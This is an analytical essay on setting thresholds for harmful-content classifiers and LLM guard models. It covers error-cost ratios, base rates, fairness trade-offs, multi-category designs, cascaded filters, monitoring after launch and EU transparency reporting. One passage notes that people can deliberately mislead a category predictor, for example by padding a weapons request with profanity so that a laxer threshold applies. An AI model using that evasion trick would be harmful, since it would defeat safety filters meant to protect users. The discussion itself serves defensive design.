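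*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) instead limits the share of passed items that are harmful. This makes sense for common harms, but a uniform limit works badly for rare ones. With a limit of 1%, the operator would have to flag about 16% of harmless items to meet the limit for profanity. The operator would not need to filter self-harm instructions or weapons, because they already make up less than 1% of traffic.

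#### Maximum F1 and other summary scores

F1 does not include the stated costs, and the threshold that maximises it depends on the base rate of the test set. At the traffic base rates in the example, maximising F1 would miss 48% of profanity, 87% of self-harm instructions and 99% of weapons items. False alarms lower precision more when the harm is rarer, so for very rare harms F1 is highest when the classifier flags almost nothing. On a test set that is half harmful, maximising F1 gives a threshold of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 20%.

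*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* maximised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts. Its evaluation used 720 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. A threshold tuned to that mix, which is 74% harmful, is unlikely to suit ordinary traffic.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* calls its other threshold "optimal" because it maximises Youden's J (recall minus the false-alarm rate). Maximising J sets the threshold where the likelihood ratio is 1, whatever the base rate. That threshold happens to match the cost-based one for weapons. For profanity, it results in four times the error cost of the best threshold and three times that of having no filter.

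#### The default of 0.5

Using a threshold of 0.5 on a calibrated probability means treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. That is reasonable for profanity in the example, but the same threshold would miss more than 99% of self-harm instructions.

If scores aren't calibrated to the operator's traffic, a threshold of 0.5 can imply almost any ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm. If the developer calibrated the filter on a dataset in which half the examples were harmful, the threshold implies that missing self-harm content is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. For the model that Yadav tested, a raw score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 24%, which implies that a miss is about 3 times as bad. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) discusses thresholds of 0.03 and 0.50 for the same prompt filter. If its scores were calibrated, 0.03 would suit an operator who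 thinks a miss is 32 times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.50 would suit one who thinks they are equally bad.

When services return only verdicts, an operator can still choose between them by weighing misses against false alarms. In the *Safety-Flag* results, GPT-4.1 mini flagged 5.7% of harmless items and missed 24.9% of harmful ones. GPT-5.4 mini, which doesn't return probabilities with its verdicts, flagged 9.7% and missed 19.4%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, GPT-5.4 mini is the better choice only when a miss is more than about 72 times as bad as a false alarm.

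### Should error rates be equal?

Cost-based thresholds produce unequal error rates by design. Some people object that this is unfair, an objection that comes from a dispute about criminal justice.

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. The argument rests on the earlier formula for precision, rearranged to give the false-alarm rate $F$ from the miss rate $M$:

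$$F = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-M)$$

If two groups have different base rates and a tool has the same precision and miss rate for both, its false-alarm rates must differ, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody. In Chouldechova's data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. With equal precision and miss rates, the false-alarm rate would have to be 63% higher for black defendants than for white defendants.

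The identity applies equally to harm categories. Suppose an operator wants 50% precision and a 20% miss rate for both profanity and self-harm instructions. The false-alarm rate must then be 4.2% for profanity, with its base rate of 5%, and 0.08% for self-harm instructions, with their base rate of 0.1%. The filter would need a d′ of about 2.6 for profanity and 4.0 for self-harm instructions. No useful but imperfect filter can meet an audit standard that requires equal precision, miss rates and false-alarm rates in every category.

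#### The case for equal rates

Equal precision across harm categories is the weakest target, because precision describes the reviewers' queue rather than what happens to users. The case for equalising miss and false-alarm rates is stronger, and an operator can do this if it lets precision differ between categories.

Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average sentences equals the extra time multiplied by the gap in false-alarm rates. Those in the group with more false alarms therefore get longer sentences on average because of the group they belong to. Similarly, a content filter can be more likely to block a person asking how to support a suicidal friend than a person asking about a film, though the first person has done nothing to deserve the higher risk.

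An outsider can also check whether rates are equal without trusting the operator's cost estimates. This is useful because an operator can justify almost any miss rate by choosing costs to fit it.

#### The case for cost-based thresholds

In the three-category example, equalizing error rates means using the common threshold of 1.43, which has no clear benefit for anyone. At that threshold, the profanity filter does more harm than good, and the classifier lets through 28% of weapons items instead of 16%.

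If some categories are harder to detect than others, the results can be worse. In the earlier audit of violence and threats, no threshold could bring both error rates for threats below about 32%. To match that rate for violence, the operator would have to make a good detector much worse, and this would not stop any more threats.

#### Categories of harm and groups of people

Distinguishing the two uses of "equal" resolves much of the disagreement. Harm categories differ in what is at stake, which is a good reason to treat them differently, and nobody is owed equal miss rates for profanity and weapons instructions.

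Differences in harm can justify different probability thresholds for different harm categories, but not for different target groups, because a threat against a Muslim is as bad as the same threat against a Christian. Error rates can still differ between groups, because base rates differ or because the filter detects threats against one group less well. An operator could equalise them with a separate threshold for each target group, but two messages with the same probability of being a threat would then be treated differently depending on whom they mention. Improving detection for the group that the filter serves worst narrows the gap without this side effect, so it should come first.

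The published audits found that some services flag harmless text about disability as self-harm more often than other harmless text. Lowering the self-harm threshold, even for good reasons, may therefore put most of the extra false alarms on disabled people. It is sensible to set thresholds by cost across categories, then check miss and false-alarm rates by group within each category. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and no mathematical identity can determine how large a gap between groups is tolerable.

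### Where the costs come from

Yadav calls the right threshold "a contested value judgment, not an engineering constant", but someone still has to supply a number. Even in medicine, analyses of a test's threshold rarely include a cost ratio. Kaivanto and Steel cite a survey of two decades of medical literature that found only 14 articles that did.

One approach is to add up monetary costs, as the lead-poisoning study did. Nearly all of the \$6,159 for a missed case came from indirect costs, which would not appear in a clinic's own accounts. The other approach is to ask people to compare outcomes. The 400-to-1 ratio for tuberculosis came from asking physicians about the value of correct diagnoses and the harm from errors. The questions covered effects on the patient and society, but also on the physician's self-esteem and reputation with colleagues.

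The choice of whom to ask about the harm from each error matters because the two errors affect different people. A false alarm affects the user whose message the filter blocks and the reviewer who has to look at it, and both can complain to the operator. A missed threat affects its target, who may not use the service at all. An operator who judges harm by complaints and staff hours will therefore tend to give missed threats too little weight.

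Experts disagree on where to set a threshold, even within one profession. Swets and colleagues describe a survey of medical directors at AIDS testing centres. A quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient whose probability of infection was above 15%, while half would wait until it was at least 95%. These thresholds imply cost ratios that differ by a factor of about 100. For reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that a miss costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false alarm, which gives thresholds from 28% down to 6%.

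People may find it easier to judge a concrete trade-off than an abstract ratio. For self-harm instructions in the example, lowering the threshold from 1.80 to 1.00 would catch 264 more harmful items per million and flag 122,900 more harmless ones. The operator can ask whether stopping one more set of instructions is worth blocking 466 more harmless messages. If the answer is yes, the operator considers a miss worse than 200 false alarms and should revise that figure.

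The right threshold also depends on what a flag does. Showing a helpline number to someone who didn't need it does very little harm, while wrongly suspending an account or calling the police does a lot. HIV testing used the same threshold to screen donated blood and to diagnose people, even though wrongly telling someone that they have HIV is much more harmful than discarding a pint of healthy blood.

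The cost of an error can also vary within a category. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while refusing a legitimate one costs about \$20 in annoyance. With Elkan's figures, the bank should refuse a \$100 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds 15%, and a \$1,000 payment when it exceeds 4%. Similarly, a platform could set a lower threshold for a threat to a named person at a known address than for a vague threat.

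Each false alarm can also do more harm as false alarms become more frequent. Swets and colleagues report that aviation officials wondered whether one true warning in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly. Buyers of cockpit warning systems nevertheless specified a high detection rate but no limit on false alarms. Content reviewers who see one real threat a week may start to dismiss flags without reading them, in which case lowering the threshold makes them miss more threats.

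### When the costs are guesses

An operator who isn't sure how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can test how much a wrong guess would matter. In the table, the self-harm threshold stays at 1.80, which is right if a miss is as bad as 200 false alarms, while the true ratio varies.

| True cost of a miss | Best threshold | Average cost there | Average cost at 1.80 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
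| 20 | 2.96 | 0.018 | 0.044 | 142% |
| 100 | 2.15 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 8% |
| 200 | 1.80 | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0% |
| 400 | 1.46 | 0.190 | 0.205 | 8% |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.435 | 0.880 | 103% |

A guess that is wrong by a factor of two raises the cost by about 8%, and one that is wrong by a factor of ten more than doubles it. If the true cost is 20, a filter with the threshold at 1.80 is worse than no filter, since passing everything would cost 0.020. The operator therefore needs the right order of magnitude, but not a precise figure.

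In a similar test, Yadav compared two ways of choosing comments for human review under 15 combinations of error costs and review costs. The first method sent reviewers the comments whose scores were closest to 0.5. The second sent them the comments on which the model gave the most uncertain answers to separate questions about insults, threats and other types of toxicity. The first was cheaper in 12 combinations, including every one in which a miss cost at least three times as much as a false alarm. A team that agrees only that misses are several times worse than false alarms can therefore choose the first method without settling the exact ratio.

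Human review also turns the single threshold into two. In Yadav's main example, a miss costs 5, a false alarm 1 and a review 0.5. If $p$ is the probability of harm, leaving a comment up has an expected cost of $5p$ and removing it $1-p$, so review has the lowest expected cost when $p$ is between 10% and 50%. If a review costs more than about 0.83, it is never worth doing. An operator can likewise vary all three figures to see which comments would be handled differently.

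The base rate needs the same test. For rare harms, β depends almost entirely on the base rate multiplied by the cost of a miss, so overestimating either one tenfold moves the threshold equally far. If a harm occurs in 1 in 100,000 items, an operator who labels 300,000 random items would expect to find three cases, and the 95% interval around a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 9.

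## Running several thresholds and checking them in use

If a filter returns a score of 0.41 and nothing else, the operator can't apply one threshold to self-harm and another to profanity, because the number doesn't reveal what the text is about. Operators can get that information, or work around its absence, in several ways:

| Design | Cost per item | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A category predictor selects the threshold | One or two model runs | A wrong category brings the wrong threshold |
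| Separate category scores | One run | False alarms add up across categories |
| One query per policy | One run per policy | False alarms add up, and so does the cost |
| A severity score with adjustable cutoffs | One run, longer if the model reasons first | The same score may not mean the same severity in every category |
| A cheap filter, then a specialist or reasoning model | One run, plus a second for some items | The second model never sees what the first one passes |
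| Human review of a middle band | One run, plus a reviewer's time for some items | Shared reviewers become a bottleneck |

### Letting a predicted category choose the threshold

In the first design, a filter scores each item, a second classifier predicts its subject, and the software looks up the threshold for that subject. The second classifier has to predict subjects for harmless text too, since the software should apply the self-harm threshold to a suicide-prevention leaflet. Llama Guard can't fill this role as it stands, because it doesn't assign a category to items it labels safe.

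When the predictor gets the category wrong, the filter applies the wrong threshold. In the earlier three-category example, the best thresholds were 2.47 for profanity and 1.00 for mass-casualty weapons, and the filter missed 16% of weapons items. A weapons item that the predictor mistakes for profanity has a 68% chance of getting through. If the predictor makes this mistake on one weapons item in ten, the miss rate for weapons rises to 21%. The opposite mistake causes more false alarms. If the predictor sends 5% of harmless text about profanity to the weapons threshold, the false-alarm rate across all harmless text about profanity doubles from 0.7% to 1.4%.

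Such mistakes can be common. In a test by Cruz Filho and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 had a low F1 score for labelling illicit acts, which suggests as much. People can also cause these mistakes deliberately, for instance by filling a request about weapons with swear words. A cautious operator can use the lowest threshold among the categories to which the predictor assigns a probability of at least 5%, although this produces more false alarms.

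### One check for each category

OpenAI's moderation service returns thirteen category scores, so an operator can set a threshold for each and flag any item that crosses at least one. This design needs no predictor and takes about as much computation as a single score.

Mistral's model card for Shieldstral, which the hosting company FriendliAI reproduces, recommends a separate query for each policy. With thirteen policies, the model must run thirteen times on every item, although each run produces only one token.

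Operators can also ask Shieldstral to be strict, moderate or lenient. Changing this instruction may shift the scores, so a threshold chosen under "moderate" may be wrong under "strict". Keeping the instruction fixed and adjusting only the threshold is simpler.

Both designs let false alarms accumulate. If 13 checks each flag 1% of harmless items, and their errors are independent, the share of harmless items that at least one check flags is

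$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{13} \approx 12\%$$

If 13 checks each flag 1% of harmless items, the share of harmless items with at least one flag can range from 1%, if all the checks flag the same items, to 13%, if no two ever do. An operator should therefore run every check on the same harmless items and count how many get at least one flag.

If the total is kept at 1% and split equally, each of the 13 independent checks can flag only about 0.08% of harmless items. For checks with a d′ of 2, this would raise the miss rate from 63% to 88%. The operator would do better to give most of the allowance to the checks for the most serious harms.

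Detections accumulate too, so testing a category on its own score alone understates what the whole filter catches.

### Searching for the thresholds together

Because the checks overlap, the best threshold for one depends on the others. In *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022), Son, Baek and colleagues, mostly from the South Korean technology company Hyperconnect, developed a way to choose all the thresholds together. They considered services that return scores for narrow subtasks, such as detecting weapons or rude gestures. A platform combines these checks with AND and OR, so one rule might remove an image if it contains a child and either a weapon or physical violence.

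The search looks for the thresholds with the highest recall at a target precision. Gradient descent, the usual way of tuning many numbers together, needs to know whether a small adjustment helps, but moving a threshold slightly often changes no verdicts at all. Son and colleagues solved this by converting scores to ranks and treating each threshold as a gradual slope when calculating the adjustments. The search minimises

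$$-\text{recall} + \alpha \max(\text{target precision} - \text{precision},\ 0)$$

where a larger α penalises missing the precision target more heavily.

They tested the method on a Korean hate speech data set with nine subtasks, counting a text as harmful if any subtask applied. The table shows recall, using the best of three α values for the joint search.

| Target precision | Threshold of 0.5 for every subtask | Greedy search, one subtask at a time | Joint search | Model trained on the whole policy |
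|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90.7% | 67.3% | 94.4% | 90.7% |
| 95% | Target not reached | 48.8% | 85.1% | 86.9% |
| 97.5% | Target not reached | 32.2% | 74.5% | 78.6% |

The joint search performed nearly as well as a model trained for the policy, and it took only seconds. But Son and colleagues don't describe a separate data set for the final test, so the gains might be smaller on new texts. They also tried the method with ten subtasks on 23,596 labelled items from Azar, a live social app. At 98.5% precision, its recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds set by experts.

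The method counts every harmful item equally, so it could miss more items from a rare category, such as self-harm instructions, in order to catch more insults. An operator can prevent this by weighting each miss by how much harm it would cause.

### One severity score with several cutoffs

Platforms also differ in how strictly they want to moderate the same subject. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a guard model that gives each item a category and a severity score from 0 to 100. A strict platform might flag everything that scores 20 or above, and a lenient one only items that score 60 or above.

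To create training data, they had a language model score texts using a rubric with five bands, each 20 points wide. They then adjusted the scores to agree with the texts' original labels, compressing the scores of safe texts into 0–40 and those of unsafe texts into 40–100. A raw score of 50 became 20 for a safe text and 70 for an unsafe one. They first trained the classifier to imitate the scores and the reasoning behind them, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for naming the right category and scoring close to the target.

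#### How existing guard models did on FlexBench

Ding and colleagues also built a benchmark, FlexBench, from 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses. A language model labeled each item benign, low, moderate, high or extreme, and human annotators checked and corrected the labels. Half of the items are benign, and the rest are spread evenly over the other four levels. The strict setting treats everything above benign as unsafe, the moderate setting everything above low, and the loose setting only high and extreme.

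The researchers chose a new threshold for each existing guard model at each setting, using separate validation items. The table gives F1 on prompts:

| | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Share of items that are unsafe* | *50%* | *37.5%* | *25%* |
| *Flagging everything* | *66.7%* | *54.5%* | *40.0%* |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0% | 75.2% | 67.1% |
| BingoGuard | 81.8% | 72.5% | 68.3% |
| WildGuard | 78.8% | 74.4% | 59.2% |
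| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7% | 54.0% | 56.6% |
| FlexGuard, fixed cutoffs | 80.6% | 83.6% | 76.6% |
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 84.0% | 83.1% | 78.3% |

Qwen3Guard lost 16 points between the strict and loose settings, which Ding and colleagues report as a relative drop of 19.2%. They conclude that adjusting the threshold doesn't make ordinary guard models reliable when strictness changes.

Much of the drop could come from the base rate, though. A filter with 83% recall and a 17% false-alarm rate at both settings would fall from an F1 of 83% to 71% because fewer items count as unsafe. Comparing models at the same setting avoids this. FlexGuard's lead over the best retuned guard model is 1 point at the strict setting and 10 at the loose one, so it seems better at separating mild harm from severe harm.

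Retuning also lowered some F1 scores. WildGuard's F1 on responses at the moderate setting fell from 77.5% with its default verdicts to 54.5% after retuning, the same as flagging everything. BingoGuard's F1 on prompts at the same setting fell from 79.1% to 72.5%. An operator who saw these results would have kept the defaults. FlexBench is therefore weak evidence against adjusting an ordinary guard model's threshold, provided the operator checks the new threshold on fresh data.

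FlexGuard's advantage over general-purpose models is also smaller than stated. Ding and colleagues report that it leads GPT-5 by 9.64% on responses, but their average scores of 80.3% and 77.4% give a relative lead of 3.7%.

#### Two ways to choose the cutoffs

The first way is to take the cutoffs from the rubric (20 for strict, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose), which needs no labelled data. The second is to try every cutoff on a small labelled set and keep the one with the highest F1. This raised FlexGuard's average F1 by only about 1.5 points over the rubric cutoffs on both prompts and responses, so the rubric cutoffs are a reasonable start for an operator without labels. An operator with labels could choose the cutoff with the lowest expected loss instead of the highest F1.

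Since FlexGuard outputs a category, an operator could give each category its own cutoff. Ding and colleagues report only pooled results, so it is unknown whether this would work. A score of 60 would have to represent similar severity for a privacy violation and for violence. FlexBench is too small to test this well. Only 38 of its responses contain sexual content, and it has no separate category for self-harm.

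### A cheap filter before an expensive one

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two models that read a written policy and reason about an item before giving a verdict. Such models take too much time and computing to run on every item. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content goes to Safety Reasoner, its own similar model. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users don't have to wait, and OpenAI can still intervene if the model finds a violation.

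Sending only some items to the reasoning model can save a lot of money. If it costs 100 times as much per item as the cheap filter and receives 5% of the traffic, the average cost per item is 6 times the filter's cost instead of 100 times.

But the first filter limits what the combination can catch. If it catches 45% of threats, as in the earlier audit example, the two models together can't catch more than 45%, however good the second one is. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold. If a low threshold would send too much harmless text to the second stage, the operator can run a dedicated threat classifier alongside the first filter.

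The second stage can be a specialist classifier instead of a reasoning model. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Such a classifier may suit common harms with plenty of examples, leaving the reasoning model for new or rare ones.

Checking many policies in one call is hard even for these models. When OpenAI supplied several at once, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got every label right on 46.3% of items, and Safety Reasoner did so on 52.2%. This is a strict measure, since a model that was 92.6% accurate on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 46% of the time. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used or which ones caused the errors. An operator who needs a decision for each category should test whether separate calls give better results.

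### Human review between two thresholds

With human review, each category has two thresholds, and how wide the band between them can be depends on the reviewers as well as the costs.

Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021) describe in *QUEST* how Facebook simulated its review system. Each queue holds similar items, such as suspected hate speech from one region, and reviewers can work only on queues they have the skills for. The company measured a review's value by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes, using the severity of the content and the number of people likely to see it.

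In one small example, moving a queue to the Texas office raised the total work by 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, with 1,660 reviewer hours available. The average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. Thresholds for different categories therefore affect each other when the same people review both categories. Sending more profanity to review can delay decisions on threats unless threats have priority, and users may see a threat while it waits for review.

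### After launch

A filter's error rates can change because users start writing about different things, attackers learn what gets through, or someone changes the model or its instructions. An operator needs several kinds of evidence to tell these causes apart.

**Samples of passed and flagged items.** The operator can estimate misses by drawing random samples each month from the score bands below each category's threshold and weighting them as described earlier. A second sample from the flagged items gives the precision. Small samples reveal only large changes. Suppose 10 of 500 items just below the threshold were harmful last month and 20 of 500 are this month. The 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.1 to +4.1 percentage points, so even an apparent doubling could be chance. Pooling several months of samples helps if the filter has stayed the same.

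**Flag rates by category** are easy to track, but for rare harms they mostly reflect harmless text. With the earlier self-harm threshold of 1.80, the filter flags 3.65% of traffic. If self-harm instructions doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% of traffic, the flag rate would rise only to 3.70%. A sudden jump is more likely to come from a change in harmless text, such as a news story about suicide, or from a change in the software.

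The operator should run a fixed set of labelled items through the filter every week. If their scores change, the model, its instructions or the surrounding software has changed. If the scores stay the same while flag rates change, the traffic has probably changed.

**Appeals and user reports.** Appeals can reveal false alarms but don't measure how common they are. Davy reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Meta's actions against nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that Meta was removing more legitimate content. The size of the increase can't be determined from these figures, because many people never appeal and some groups appeal more than others. Uneven appeal rates also make appeals a poor basis for comparing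 categories. If 20% of people appeal a wrongful flag for profanity and 2% appeal one for self-harm, equal numbers of false alarms will produce ten times as many successful appeals about profanity. User reports have the same limitation as a measure of misses.

**Base rates.** The operator should also re-estimate how common each harm is. In the earlier example, if self-harm instructions became twice as common, the best threshold on raw scores would fall from 1.80 to 1.46. An operator who uses calibrated probabilities should update the calibration instead of the threshold.

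Each new model version needs a new audit by category, because an upgrade can improve the average and still make some categories much worse, as Kang and colleagues found with Llama Guard. If the old and new versions run on the same live traffic, people can find which one makes fewer errors by labeling only the items on which the two disagree, since both are right or both are wrong on all the others. This comparison doesn't give either version's miss rate, so it can't replace the audit.

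A change of policy also requires new labels. In FlexBench, switching from the strict to the loose setting relabels half of the unsafe items as safe. An operator who kept the old labels would count decisions that are correct under the new policy as errors.

### What platforms must report in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to report how they use automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible rate of error. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Very large platforms must also break the indicators down by official EU language.

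The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out a common reporting template, which very large platforms first had to use for the second half of 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall, with a separate row for each moderation system, such as a classifier. They may add rows for each "category of content", but the regulation's examples are image, audio, video and text, not kinds of harm. A company could therefore report a single row if it used one classifier for everything, but it would have to report the errors of a separate threat classifier if it had one.

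The template is also unclear about what recall means. Platforms are supposed to report it "for automatically removed content", but that content doesn't include the violations a classifier missed, which are needed to calculate recall. Wei and colleagues had already warned that the law itself doesn't specify which data or correct labels platforms should use to measure accuracy.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports that eight large social media platforms made with the template. Some of the overall figures were:

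| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's accuracy rounds to 100% although its recall is 52%. If YouTube's three figures for user content come from the same sample, about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the classifier caught about one violation in 670, so flagging nothing would have been almost exactly as accurate.

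Platforms may also be measuring different things. Social Media Today reports that TikTok said its automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, the same number as TikTok's recall in the EU report. If TikTok counted only the violations it found, the figure leaves out those that both its software and its reviewers missed. It would then measure how much of its moderation TikTok has automated, and readers couldn't compare it with YouTube's recall.

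Trujillo and colleagues describe breakdowns by language and by country, but none by harm category. Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official languages and X for seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave them by country. Pinterest gave only overall figures. Platforms must count their moderation actions by category, and the European Commission points out that readers can now compare how many decisions platforms make on subjects such as cyber violence. But one platform may remove more threats than another because it hosts more of them or because it makes more mistakes.

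Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) includes a measure of the company's global enforcement precision, which Meta says it is publishing for the first time, but precision does not measure how much violating content the company misses.

Davy thinks the accuracy information that platforms have published under Article 15 is essentially meaningless. He suggests asking the largest platforms to include precision and recall in their yearly risk assessments, and using the law's provision that gives approved researchers access to internal data. Platforms can also publish more detailed breakdowns than the template requires without being asked, and the European Commission encourages them to do so.
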